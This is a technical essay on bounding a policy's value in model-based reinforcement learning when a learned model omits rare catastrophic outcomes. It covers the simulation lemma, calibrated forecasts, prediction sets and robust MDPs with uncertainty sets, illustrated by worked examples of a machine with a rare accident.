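# Bounding the value of a policy when a learned model may omit rare catastrophes

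## How a learned model can misjudge the value of a policy

In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer learns to predict the consequences of actions and then uses the predictions to choose among courses of action. The main attraction is that a robot arm or a self-driving car can make thousands of mistakes inside a model without breaking anything. Engineers call the predictor an environment model, a dynamics model or, lately, a "world model". *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses for it: planning while the system operates, training a policy on imagined experience, and testing candidate policies before deployment.

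All of these uses involve comparing expected values, which are only as complete as the list of outcomes used to calculate them. A model learns from records of what has happened. If a very harmful outcome is also rare, the records may not contain it, and the model may give it no probability. The expected value then leaves out its harm. The size of the error depends on how bad the outcome would have been, and records without the outcome contain no information about that.

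### Basic terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a decision problem by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

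V(s) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …], starting from state s.

Formal definitions usually limit the rewards. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) keeps every reward between 0 and 1, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every reward to lie between −R_max and R_max. With such a limit, no policy can have a value below −R_max/(1 − γ).

A learned model replaces the true transition probabilities with estimates from data. Where states and actions are few, the standard estimate is a ratio of counts, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give in this form:

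P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s in the data, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that s′ came next. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to predict the recorded next states. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, which for P̂(· | s, a) is {s′ : P̂(s′ | s, a) > 0}.

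A prediction set gives up on exact probabilities and offers a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one. For a situation X with outcome Y, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the usual requirement on the set C(X) as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The miscoverage, α, is the probability that the true outcome falls outside the set, and the user chooses its upper limit in advance (for example, 0.05). A common method fits a predictor to half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and widens the prediction until it covers a little over a fraction 1 − α of that second half. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is very inaccurate, provided the cases are drawn independently from one distribution. It limits how often the true outcome falls outside the set, but not how extreme those outcomes can be.

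### A machine with no accidents on record

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 on every step, with γ = 0.99. Each step has a 0.0001 chance of an accident, which ends the run and brings a penalty of L one step later. The policy is to keep the machine running.

An engineer watches a machine run for 1,000 steps without an accident and fits a model by counting, so the model gives "still running" a probability of 1. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the policy's value under the model is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Such a sample is common even if the true chance of an accident is 0.0001 per step, because the probability of 1,000 steps without one is then 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90%.

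The true value V follows from looking one step ahead. The machine earns 1 now. With probability 0.9999 it then faces the same prospect again, one step later, and with probability 0.0001 it loses L:

V = 1 + 0.99·(0.9999·V − 0.0001·L).

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = (1 − 0.99·0.0001·L) / (1 − 0.99·0.9999).

| Cost of the accident, L | Value from the fitted model | True value |
|---|---|---|
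| 0 | 100 | 99.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 100 | about −881 |

The data and the fitted model are the same in every row, but the right decision depends on L. If leaving the machine switched off is worth 0, the engineer should run it only when L is below about 10,100. Knowing L and writing it into the reward function would not help, because the model multiplies L by a probability of zero. Since V falls linearly as L grows, the gap between the model's estimate of 100 and V has no upper limit.

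The first row shows how much of this error comes from the size of the loss. With L = 0, the model is off by 0.98. Lobel and Parr prove that no larger error is possible when every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are wrong by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event). Their proof uses almost the same machine, with one state that gives a reward of 1 forever and another that gives no reward. So the error in the probabilities is tiny by the usual standard, and it is harmless unless the accident causes a loss outside the usual range of rewards.

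Luo and colleagues point out that the count estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. But no single sample of 1,000 steps gives a value close to the true −881. In about 90% of samples, the estimated accident probability is zero and the estimated value is 100. Another 9% or so contain exactly one accident, so the estimated probability is 0.001, ten times too high, and the estimated value is near −8,900 for L = 100,000.

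Training for accuracy also does little to correct a model's estimate of the accident's probability. Suppose a predictor gives the accident a probability of one in a billion when the true probability is one in ten thousand. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, is only about 0.0015 bits per step. An engineer who compared models by their average predictive score would therefore have trouble telling this predictor from a perfect one. Yet with L = 100,000, the policy's value under this predictor is still 99.99.

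### Records made mostly of successes

More data would help with the machine, since a long enough record will include an accident. Real records often have a further defect because they come from people trying to avoid failure and policies meant to avoid it. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) describe driving models that learned only from expert drivers and tend to generate a safe future even when given a hazardous steering command. To correct this, they added clips from a driving simulator in which some vehicles had random steering and speed.

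Learned models in robotics can also miss failures. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve configurations of current world models on actions that ought to fail, such as gripping an object too weakly or letting go too early, and scored how often the predicted video showed the failure. Scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 out of 100. After further training on recordings of mostly successful attempts, one model's score for completing ordinary tasks rose from 14 to 92, while its score for showing failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1.

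In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes of scene, such as a shift in an object's position, that sharply lower a policy's success rate. They then tested whether seven world models reproduced the drop. On one of the two simulated platforms, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop.

These are everyday failures, such as a dropped cup or a missed basket, and they happen often enough to count. The benchmarks therefore cannot show how a model handles an event with a probability of one in ten thousand. They do show that errors in predicting failure tend to be optimistic, even where examples of failure would be easy to collect.

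The shortage of data is harder to fix for very rare events. Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly 200 million miles by February 2026, but Waymo (2026) calls some events "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". It generates them instead, using a model first trained on a huge and varied set of videos. Its examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road. This solves part of the problem by letting engineers see how the car responds. But calculating an expected value also requires knowing how often such events happen, which the generated examples don't show.

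A planner can make the effect of model errors worse because it chooses which situations to enter. *Deep SPI* (2025) explains that a world model's accuracy is guaranteed only on average over its training data, and the policy that collected those data may have visited some regions rarely or never. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that, for an idealised learner, even a perfect training score ensures correct predictions only for the situations and actions that the training process can reach. Predictions elsewhere can be anything, and a planner seeking high values will drift towards situations where they are too optimistic.

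### Inside and outside the model's coverage

A single identity separates what a model supplies from what it lacks. Let U be the total reward of a run. Call the run "inside" if everything in it belongs to the set of outcomes the model covers, and "outside" if anything does not, and let q be the probability of an outside run. Then

E[U] = (1 − q)·E[U | inside] + q·E[U | outside].

This is ordinary probability theory and assumes nothing about the model.

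To apply it to the machine, it helps to read the discount factor as a 0.01 chance, at each step, that the run stops for some harmless reason. This is a standard reinterpretation and leaves the expected values as they were. A run now ends either harmlessly or in an accident, and the probability of an accident is q = 0.000099/0.010099, or about 0.0098. Runs last 99.02 steps on average whichever way they end. An inside run is therefore worth 99.02 on average and an outside run 99.02 − L, so that

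E[U] = 99.02 − 0.0098·L,

which reproduces every row of the table.

The fitted model gets the inside average nearly right, at 100. It sets q to zero, and about E[U | outside] it has no information at all. Suppose the engineer could obtain two more numbers from somewhere: a cap q̄ on the probability of leaving the covered set, and a worst value u below which no run can fall. As long as u is below the inside average,

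E[U] ≥ (1 − q̄)·E[U | inside] + q̄·u.

For example, with q̄ = 0.02 and u = −100,000, the policy is worth at least about −1,900. This bound is valid but well below the true value of −881, and it rises as the cap q̄ decreases.

The bound requires both a worst value, u, and a cap on q. Without a cap, q could be as high as 1, and the bound would be u itself, which only tells us that the policy is no worse than the worst possible outcome. With a positive cap but no worst value, there is no bound at all. For example, if L is 103 million, the machine's value can be below minus one million even with q under 0.01. A worst value is unnecessary only if q is exactly 0, which the fitted model assumes on the basis of 1,000 steps.

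Prediction sets have the same problem. Since q is about 0.0098, the set of all accident-free runs contains the true outcome more than 99% of the time, so it is a valid 99% prediction set even though it excludes every accident. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object to rules that consider only the outcomes inside the set, because a loss outside it may be orders of magnitude larger than any loss inside. Their own method also accounts for losses outside the set, which requires assuming that losses have a finite maximum. Suwandi's bound on value error similarly has one term for prediction error where the training data give good coverage and another for the probability of entering a branch where they do not. Suwandi proves that both terms are necessary, again for bounded returns.

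### Three ways to leave an outcome out

An outcome can end up outside for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what an engineer can do about it.

The hardest error to correct is a state missing from the model. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) gives the example of a person buying insurance who is unaware of some contingencies. Similarly, the engineer's model would omit the accident if its only state were "running". A neural network can produce the same result even when no one has overlooked a state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe models that compress their observations and discard the feature that marks a hazard, so the planner cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Adjusting the probabilities does not help in either case, because the model has no separate entry for the dangerous state.

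Alternatively, the model lists the state but gives it probability zero. Estimating probabilities by counting does this to any outcome that has not yet occurred. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, an untried action gets equal probabilities for all next states, so a model with the two states "running" and "accident" starts at one half for each. A single uneventful step then lowers the probability of an accident from one half to zero. The same problem arises in language modelling. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, from 1996, points out that if the word "the" never follows "burnish" in a body of text, counting makes the phrase impossible, which is plainly wrong. One simple repair is to add one to the count of every pair of words. For the machine, that repair turns 0 out of 1,000 into 1 out of 1,002, roughly ten times the true probability. The estimate is no longer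 zero, but it comes from the rule and hardly at all from the machine.

Finally, an engineer may cut off an outcome to which the model did give some probability. Planners do this to save computation. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) describes a planner that fully considers a few primary outcomes of each action and a limited number of exceptions. Once a plan has used up its exceptions, the planner ignores all but the primary outcomes and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) gives the example of a robot that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed, a risk that such a cut can hide. A prediction set makes the same kind of cut, because it excludes any outcome that scores as too unusual. This is the most hopeful of the cases because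 the engineer can still get an estimate of q from the full model, though the estimate is no better than that model.

### Five views and three questions

One view is that an accurate enough model needs no supplement, so the engineer should improve the estimates until the error in value is small and then act on them. Robust planning replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a collection of transition probabilities any of which might be the true ones, and judges each policy by its lowest value over the set. Wang and Dobriban keep the prediction set and add a penalty for outcomes outside it, in proportion to the miscoverage and to the extra loss that could occur there. Others cap the probability of catastrophe instead of penalizing it, and would reject any policy for the machine that led to an accident in more than, say, one run in 10,000. A Bayesian approach gives the accident some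 probability before any data arrive, so that 1,000 steps without an accident reduce that probability but never bring it to zero.

The choice among these views depends largely on three questions. Can data bound the probability of an event that has never been observed? If so, does a bound for one step under one policy still hold over thousands of steps and under a different policy? And is there a limit to how large losses can be? The third question matters most. If losses have no limit, multiplying a small probability by the largest possible loss cannot give a finite bound, but it is still possible to set and meet a cap on the probability alone.

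## The view that an accurate model is enough

The view that an accurate model is enough rests on a theorem that if a model gets every transition nearly right, it also gets the value of every policy nearly right. On this view, an allowance for missing outcomes would only make the policy too cautious.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers call this theorem the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved it on the way to an algorithm that learns to act well in an unknown MDP within a manageable number of steps. They compare two MDPs with the same states and actions, in which no expected reward and no transition probability differs by more than α. If α is small enough, every policy has nearly the same value in both. To keep the error in value below ε, α must be of the order of

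(ε / (N·T·G))²,

where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter given the discounting, and G is the largest total reward possible in T steps.

The proof sets aside transitions whose probability is at most a small threshold β. From any state, these have a total probability of at most βN, so the chance of taking one within T steps is at most βNT. Runs that include one can therefore contribute at most βNTG to the value. On all other runs, each transition has a probability above β, so an error of α changes that probability by a fraction of at most α/β, and the errors stay small even when multiplied over T steps. The model can thus have large relative errors on rare events, because G limits their effect on the value. Kearns and Singh assume a fixed upper limit on expected rewards, which they call necessary for results of this kind. They handle negative rewards by adding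 a large enough constant to every reward.

Later versions measure the model's error differently. Let ε_R be the largest error in expected reward, and let ε_T be the largest L1 distance between the true and modelled distributions of the next state, which is twice their total variation distance. For rewards between 0 and 1, the usual bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

This bound can be very loose, because it counts a fresh error at every step, even after the two models have nothing left in common. With γ = 0.99 and a total variation distance of 0.02, it allows an error of 198, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr replaced it with a bound that no one can improve:

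|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the same numbers, this gives about 66.

Their proof tracks how much the two models still agree about where the system is. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Both models start in the same state, so the overlap begins at 1. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlapping probability moves to the same places in both models. After t steps, at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains. With a total variation distance of 0.0001, that is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. Where the models overlap, their rewards differ by at most ε_R. Elsewhere, the worst case is a reward of 1 in one model and 0 in the other. The difference in value is therefore at most the sum over t of

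γ^t · [1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t],

which adds up to the exact bound.

The result also limits the loss from using the model to choose a policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the model falls short of the best policy by at most twice the bound, since the model may overrate the former and underrate the latter. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to policies that depend on the whole history of a run. An engineer who knows that the model is accurate and that rewards lie in a narrow range therefore has a very strong case for trusting the expected value.

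### The accident inside the bound

The machine with L = 0 reaches the bound exactly. When ε_R = 0 and ε_T/2 = 0.0001, the bound and the error are both 0.98.

The same calculation works for a costly accident once the cost takes the form of a reward per step. Suppose that L = 10,000, and that a machine that has had an accident stays broken and loses 100 on every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, those losses add up to 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 at the time of the accident, so the machine's value is the same as before. Rewards now run from −100 to 1, a range of 101. Adding 100 to every reward and dividing by 101 brings them between 0 and 1, where the bound of 0.98 applies. In the original units, the bound is 101 times as large:

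101 × 0.9803 ≈ 99.0.

The fitted model's value is 100 and the true value is 0.99, so the actual error is also 99.0. For L = 100,000, the range is 1,001, and both the bound and the error are about 981. (Treating the loss of 10,000 as a single reward would also give a valid bound, but a needlessly loose one of about 9,800.)

The lemma therefore holds for the machine however large the loss from the accident, but the accuracy it requires depends on that loss. With L = 100,000, keeping the error in value below 1 requires a transition error of no more than about one in ten million. Current versions have the same feature. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) bounds the gap between a policy's value in a simulator and in reality by a quantity proportional to the largest reward. The data requirement can grow much faster than the range. In the analysis by Kearns and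 Singh, the number of visits needed to each state grows with the fourth power of G, so a hundredfold increase in G multiplies it by 100 million. That many visits are sufficient for their proof, but a sharper analysis may show that fewer are enough.

A defender of the view can accept all this and ask for a more accurate model, but it is then hard to tell whether a given model is accurate enough.

### What a good fit establishes

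Engineers usually train a model to minimize its mean squared error or to maximize its average log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The simulation lemma instead requires a limit on the largest error over all states and actions, which Luo and colleagues describe as hard to achieve or assess in practice. An engineer evaluating a single policy can ignore states that the policy never visits, but the model must still be accurate in the states that the policy does visit.

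Mean squared error barely changes when a model omits an event with a probability of 0.0001. If "running" is coded as 0 and "accident" as 1, a predictor that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 0.0001. The best possible predictor always predicts 0.0001, and its error is 0.00009999. This reduces the error by one part in ten thousand, which noise in training would hide.

The wrong model can even have a higher log-likelihood than the true one. On a test record of 1,000 steps without an accident, the fitted model gets a perfect score because it assigns every observed step a probability of 1. The true probabilities score slightly worse because they include some chance of an accident. A single accident would reverse the ranking, because the fitted model assigns it a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An engineer therefore cannot detect the model's error with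 this test until an accident occurs.

A low Kullback–Leibler divergence also gives only a weak guarantee on the error in value. For the earlier predictor that put the probability of the accident at one in a billion, the divergence was 0.0015 bits. Pinsker's inequality, the standard way to convert a divergence into a limit on total variation distance, gives 0.023, over 200 times the actual distance. With a distance of 0.023, the exact bound allows an error in value of 69 for rewards between 0 and 1, and of more than 69,000 for the machine with L = 100,000.

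A model can fit its data well and still produce a poor controller, even when no rare event is involved. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a cart that must balance a pole. On data from the whole range of states, they found no clear relation between a model's likelihood and the reward of a controller that used it. They then took one model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would make the controller fail without lowering the likelihood. The controller's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Such a model might never arise by accident, but checking its likelihood would not have revealed the problem. They proposed giving more weight to data near a successful run. This helped when data were scarce, but it gives the least weight to situations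 in which something has gone badly wrong.

### Training a model for the policies that will use it

If average fit is the wrong target, engineers can train the model to reduce the errors that matter to a policy. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) applied the simulation lemma twice to bound how far a policy trained in a model can fall short of the best policy. The bound depends on the model's average error in the situations those two policies lead to. They therefore collected more data from environments where they estimated the model's error to be largest, and the resulting policies performed better in unfamiliar environments.

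Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, take the idea further. They look for the model M̂ that minimizes the largest error in value over all policies of interest:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment. Searching every policy is too expensive, so they train a second network, a critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones. They prove that a policy's error in value is at most a constant times the total one-step error it meets along the way. A policy that treats model error as its reward will therefore seek out the places where the model most needs correction. The engineer runs it in the real environment, retrains the model on what it finds, and repeats the process.

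Dann and colleagues tested this on five simulated control tasks, using initial data with too few examples of sensitive situations such as ground contact and joint limits. Compared with ordinary training on the initial data, their method cut prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error also fell in four tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081.

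In a further experiment, they learned simulators for four tasks from a million real steps each, then trained new policies entirely inside them. These policies performed nearly optimally in all four tasks. Policies trained in the comparison simulators, which were learned from data collected by a reward-seeking policy, failed in three. The new method trained its final simulator by likelihood, so the gain seems to come mainly from collecting better data.

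This is good evidence that policy-aware training corrects errors that a learner can find. The guarantees also depend on coverage. No policy of interest may visit a situation more than κ times as often as it appears in the data, where κ is a constant that the paper calls "the critical bottleneck".

The method fails on the machine even though the machine satisfies this condition. The policy has only one situation to cover, a running machine, and the engineer has 1,000 observations of it. However, the data can still omit an outcome of that situation, the accident. In about 90% of samples, the real and simulated data both contain only running machines, so the critic finds no error. Sampling for longer would eventually reveal the accident, but only by causing one. Causing a failure is acceptable when the system is a pendulum. Even in such settings, Dann and colleagues steer data collection towards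 competent behaviour, to avoid wasting samples on, for example, the motion of a robot that has already fallen. In a catastrophe, however, the events after the failure determine the loss.

One argument against training by likelihood works differently for rare events. It uses a coin whose chance of heads is 1/4 in most rounds and 3/4 in a few. Training by likelihood leads to the average chance, slightly above 1/4. Training on total variation distance leads to 1/4, which is closer to the truth in most rounds and gives a smaller average error. But if heads meant an accident, the expected loss would depend on the average chance, so the likelihood-trained model would estimate it better.

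### Acting on calibrated forecasts

Another argument for acting on a model's probabilities requires them to be calibrated, but does not require every transition to be accurate. Forecasts are calibrated if, whenever the forecast for an event is p, the event happens on a fraction p of those occasions. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, explain that anyone who wants to maximize expected utility should then act as if each forecast were true. Across occasions with the same forecast, the average utility of any action equals the expected utility computed from the forecast, so the action with the highest computed utility also has the highest average utility. They trace this result to work by Foster and Vohra in 1997.

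The guarantee holds only among policies that use nothing but the forecast. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who always reports an event's overall frequency. These forecasts are calibrated, but they do not separate dangerous occasions from safe ones. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats calibration as strictly weaker than the best possible prediction, though calibration lets decision makers act as though they had the best prediction. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that acting on the forecast still gives the best worst-case result under decision calibration, a weaker and more practical condition than full calibration.

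For the machine, this argument has an advantage over the simulation lemma because it does not depend on the range of rewards. A forecast of 0.0001 on every step is calibrated and leads to the right decision at any L. For example, it leads to running the machine if L is 10,000 and leaving it off if L is 100,000.

The problem returns when forecasts are only nearly calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) points out that perfect calibration is never really achieved in practice, and studies how to measure the remaining error from samples. A forecast of zero for the accident is wrong by only 0.0001, but with L = 100,000 it leaves out an expected loss of 10 per step, ten times the reward for running. In a record of 1,000 steps without an accident, the observed frequency is also zero, so the wrong forecast would look better calibrated than the true probability.

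Statisticians have developed separate checks for extreme outcomes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that forecasts can meet standard definitions of calibration but still be unreliable for extreme events, and considers adding a penalty for such errors during training. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) adjusts a finished forecast at and above a chosen threshold and leaves the relative probabilities below it unchanged. It distinguishes between how often outcomes exceed the threshold and how severe they are when they do. The machine's record can't be used to check either one because it contains no accidents, so the observed frequency is zero and there are no severities to compare with the forecast.

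## The view that one should plan against the worst model in a set

A record of 1,000 steps without an accident makes a high accident probability implausible, but the exact probability remains unknown. A robust planner therefore judges each policy by the worst model that is still plausible given the data.

The idea dates from the 1970s. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) treated the unknown probabilities as the choice of a second player, and gave algorithms for a player who minimizes the policy's value and for one who maximizes it. White and Eldeib's *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) described the possible probabilities by finitely many linear inequalities, which can express statistical confidence limits or verbal statements of likelihood. Givan, Leach and Dean's *Bounded-parameter Markov decision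 processes* (2000) gave every transition probability a lower and an upper limit. Researchers now call such a model an interval MDP. The modern theory comes mostly from Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

### Lower and upper values

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set. A policy's lower value is its smallest value over all models in the uncertainty set, and its upper value is its largest.

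For an arbitrary uncertainty set, finding these values can require a search over whole models. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui worked with rectangular sets, which make the problem much easier. A rectangular set consists of a separate set U(s, a) for each state and action, and any choice from one can go with any choice from another. The worst probabilities for each state and action can then be found on their own, and the lower value of a policy π satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation:

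V_low(s) = Σ_a π(a | s)·[R(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′)·V_low(s′)].

The upper value satisfies the same equation with a maximum in place of the minimum. To find the policy with the highest lower value, the planner takes the action with the largest bracketed term in each state instead of averaging over actions.

The planner solves the equation by starting from any guess, such as zero everywhere, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their expectations differ by at most d under any P, and so do the minima. Multiplying by γ reduces the difference to at most γ·d. The guesses therefore converge to a single solution, a result that Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, credits to Iyengar. Taking the minimum can add little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003),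 in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, described the uncertainty by limits on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found that the worst-case complexity was the same as for the ordinary Bellman recursion.

Intervals make the minimum especially simple. Suppose the machine can also jam, and the table gives the current guesses of the values.

| Next state | Value | Allowed probability | Worst case | Best case |
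|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | −10,000 | 0 to 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Jam | 50 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Running | 100 | 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.947 | 0.99 |

The planner orders the next states from worst to best and gives each its lowest allowed probability. These add up to 0.91, which leaves 0.09 to distribute. The planner adds 0.003 to the accident and then 0.04 to the jam, which brings both to their upper limits, and gives the remaining 0.047 to "running". The expected next value is then 67.2, the lowest possible, because any other allowed choice would move probability from a worse state to a better one. For the upper value, the planner reverses the order and gets 99.5. The order can change as the guesses change, so the planner sorts the states again on every sweep.

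### The guarantee

If the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities, the true value of every policy lies between its lowest and highest values across the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) constructed such a set from an observed history, as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability 1 − δ. The bounds then hold with confidence 1 − δ for all policies at once, including one the planner chose after looking at the data. The same reasoning bounds the probability of reaching a dangerous state, and engineers use that bound to build shields that block risky actions.

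*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard way to build an interval MDP. The engineer computes a confidence interval for each transition probability from the transition's count, and uses the interval from 0 to 1 where there are no data. An interval MDP therefore becomes more pessimistic where data are missing, unlike a fitted model.

All the intervals must contain the true probabilities at the same time, so the engineer divides the permitted error δ among them, which makes each interval wider. For a transition that never occurred in 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval for a proportion, reaches 0.0037 at 95% confidence. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 100,000 possible transitions, and dividing the 5% error among them raises the upper limit to about 0.015.

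For the machine, let the uncertainty set contain every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.003 from the fitted model. This is about the highest accident probability that 1,000 uneventful steps leave plausible at 95% confidence. The worst model in the set moves a probability of 0.003 from "running" to the accident. With L = 10,000,

V_low = 1 + 0.99·(0.997·V_low − 0.003·10,000),

which gives V_low = −28.7/0.01297, or about −2,213. Starting from zero, the first sweep gives −28.7 and the second −57.0, and it takes about 590 sweeps to come within 1 of the answer. The best model in the set has no accidents, so the upper value is 100. The true value, 0.99, lies between them.

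### Which sets include the missing outcome

The guarantee requires the true model to be in the set, and some popular sets can never contain it if the data omit an outcome. Let P̂ be the fitted distribution of the next state and Q any other candidate. One common set limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P̂ to Q:

KL(Q‖P̂) = Σ Q(s′)·ln(Q(s′)/P̂(s′)) ≤ r.

If P̂ gives the accident probability zero and Q does not, the ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. A set with any finite radius r therefore excludes Q. A set that limits the ratio Q(s′)/P̂(s′) directly also excludes Q, because any multiple of zero is zero. With either set, the machine's lower and upper values are both 100, as they would be if the engineer knew the value exactly.

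Reversing the divergence changes the result. Let m be the total probability that Q gives to outcomes missing from P̂. On the observed outcomes, write Q as (1 − m)·Q′, where Q′ adds up to 1. Then

KL(P̂‖Q) = KL(P̂‖Q′) − ln(1 − m).

The first term is never negative and is zero when Q′ = P̂, so the condition KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ r allows any m up to 1 − e^(−r). For r = 0.003, this limit is 0.002996.

This set can also be described in terms of likelihood. If P̂ comes from n observations, their log-likelihood is exactly n·KL(P̂‖Q) lower under Q than under P̂. The set therefore contains all the models that make the observations at least e^(−nr) times as probable as P̂ does. With n = 1,000 and r = 0.003, e^(−nr) is about 5%.

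The next table compares the sets for the machine after 1,000 uneventful steps, with L = 10,000.

| Uncertainty set | Highest accident probability | Lower value |
|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P̂) ≤ r, for any r | 0 | 100 |
| Q(s′)/P̂(s′) ≤ c, for any c | 0 | 100 |
| KL(P̂‖Q) ≤ 0.003 | 0.002996 | −2,210 |
| Total variation distance ≤ 0.003 | 0.003 | −2,213 |
| 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.0037 | −2,598 |
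| 95% L1 ball | 0.043 | −8,077 |

The last row uses a standard confidence limit on the L1 distance. This limit holds for any distribution on two outcomes, including an even split, where frequencies vary most from sample to sample, so it is needlessly wide for an event that almost never happens. A Clopper–Pearson interval depends on the observed count and is much narrower here.

A total variation set can also exclude the accident because of how the distance is defined. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that the definition used in earlier work on learning in robust MDPs implicitly required Q to give probability only to outcomes that P̂ already covers. They dropped this requirement and proved that the usual method of computing the minimum still works. Intervals can have a similar problem. Schnitzer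 and colleagues explain that methods for more complex goals often assume that the possible next states are known in advance. This assumption is harmless if the list of states comes from knowledge of the machine, but it excludes the accident if the list comes from the 1,000 observed steps.

If the model has no state for the accident, the engineer can add a state for "anything else". The engineer then has to give that state a value, and the lower bound on the policy's value depends heavily on that choice.

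If a model does list the accident, a KL set around it can include models in which the accident is much more likely. Around the true model, a radius of 0.003 in KL(Q‖P) lets the accident's probability rise from 0.0001 to about 0.0016, a factor of 16. The difficulty is then learning the model. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) bound the number of samples that a planner needs when it can draw next states for any state and action. Their bounds depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the model that generates the data.

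The dependence is clearest for a large radius. A distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome s′ has a divergence of ln(1/P(s′)) from P. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p_min), the set therefore includes, for each listed outcome, a distribution that makes it certain, so only the worst outcome matters. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for each state and action is then of the order of 1/p_min, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly the number needed to see every possible outcome at least once.

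For the machine, p_min is 0.0001 and the critical radius is about 9.2. At that radius, the lower value around the true model is 1 − 0.99·10,000 = −9,899, since the worst case is an immediate accident. Around a model fitted to a record without accidents, it is 100. A single observed accident can therefore change the answer completely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on the number of samples at a radius of 0.003 is still about 550 times that for an ordinary MDP. The gap disappears only when the radius is below about 0.0001.

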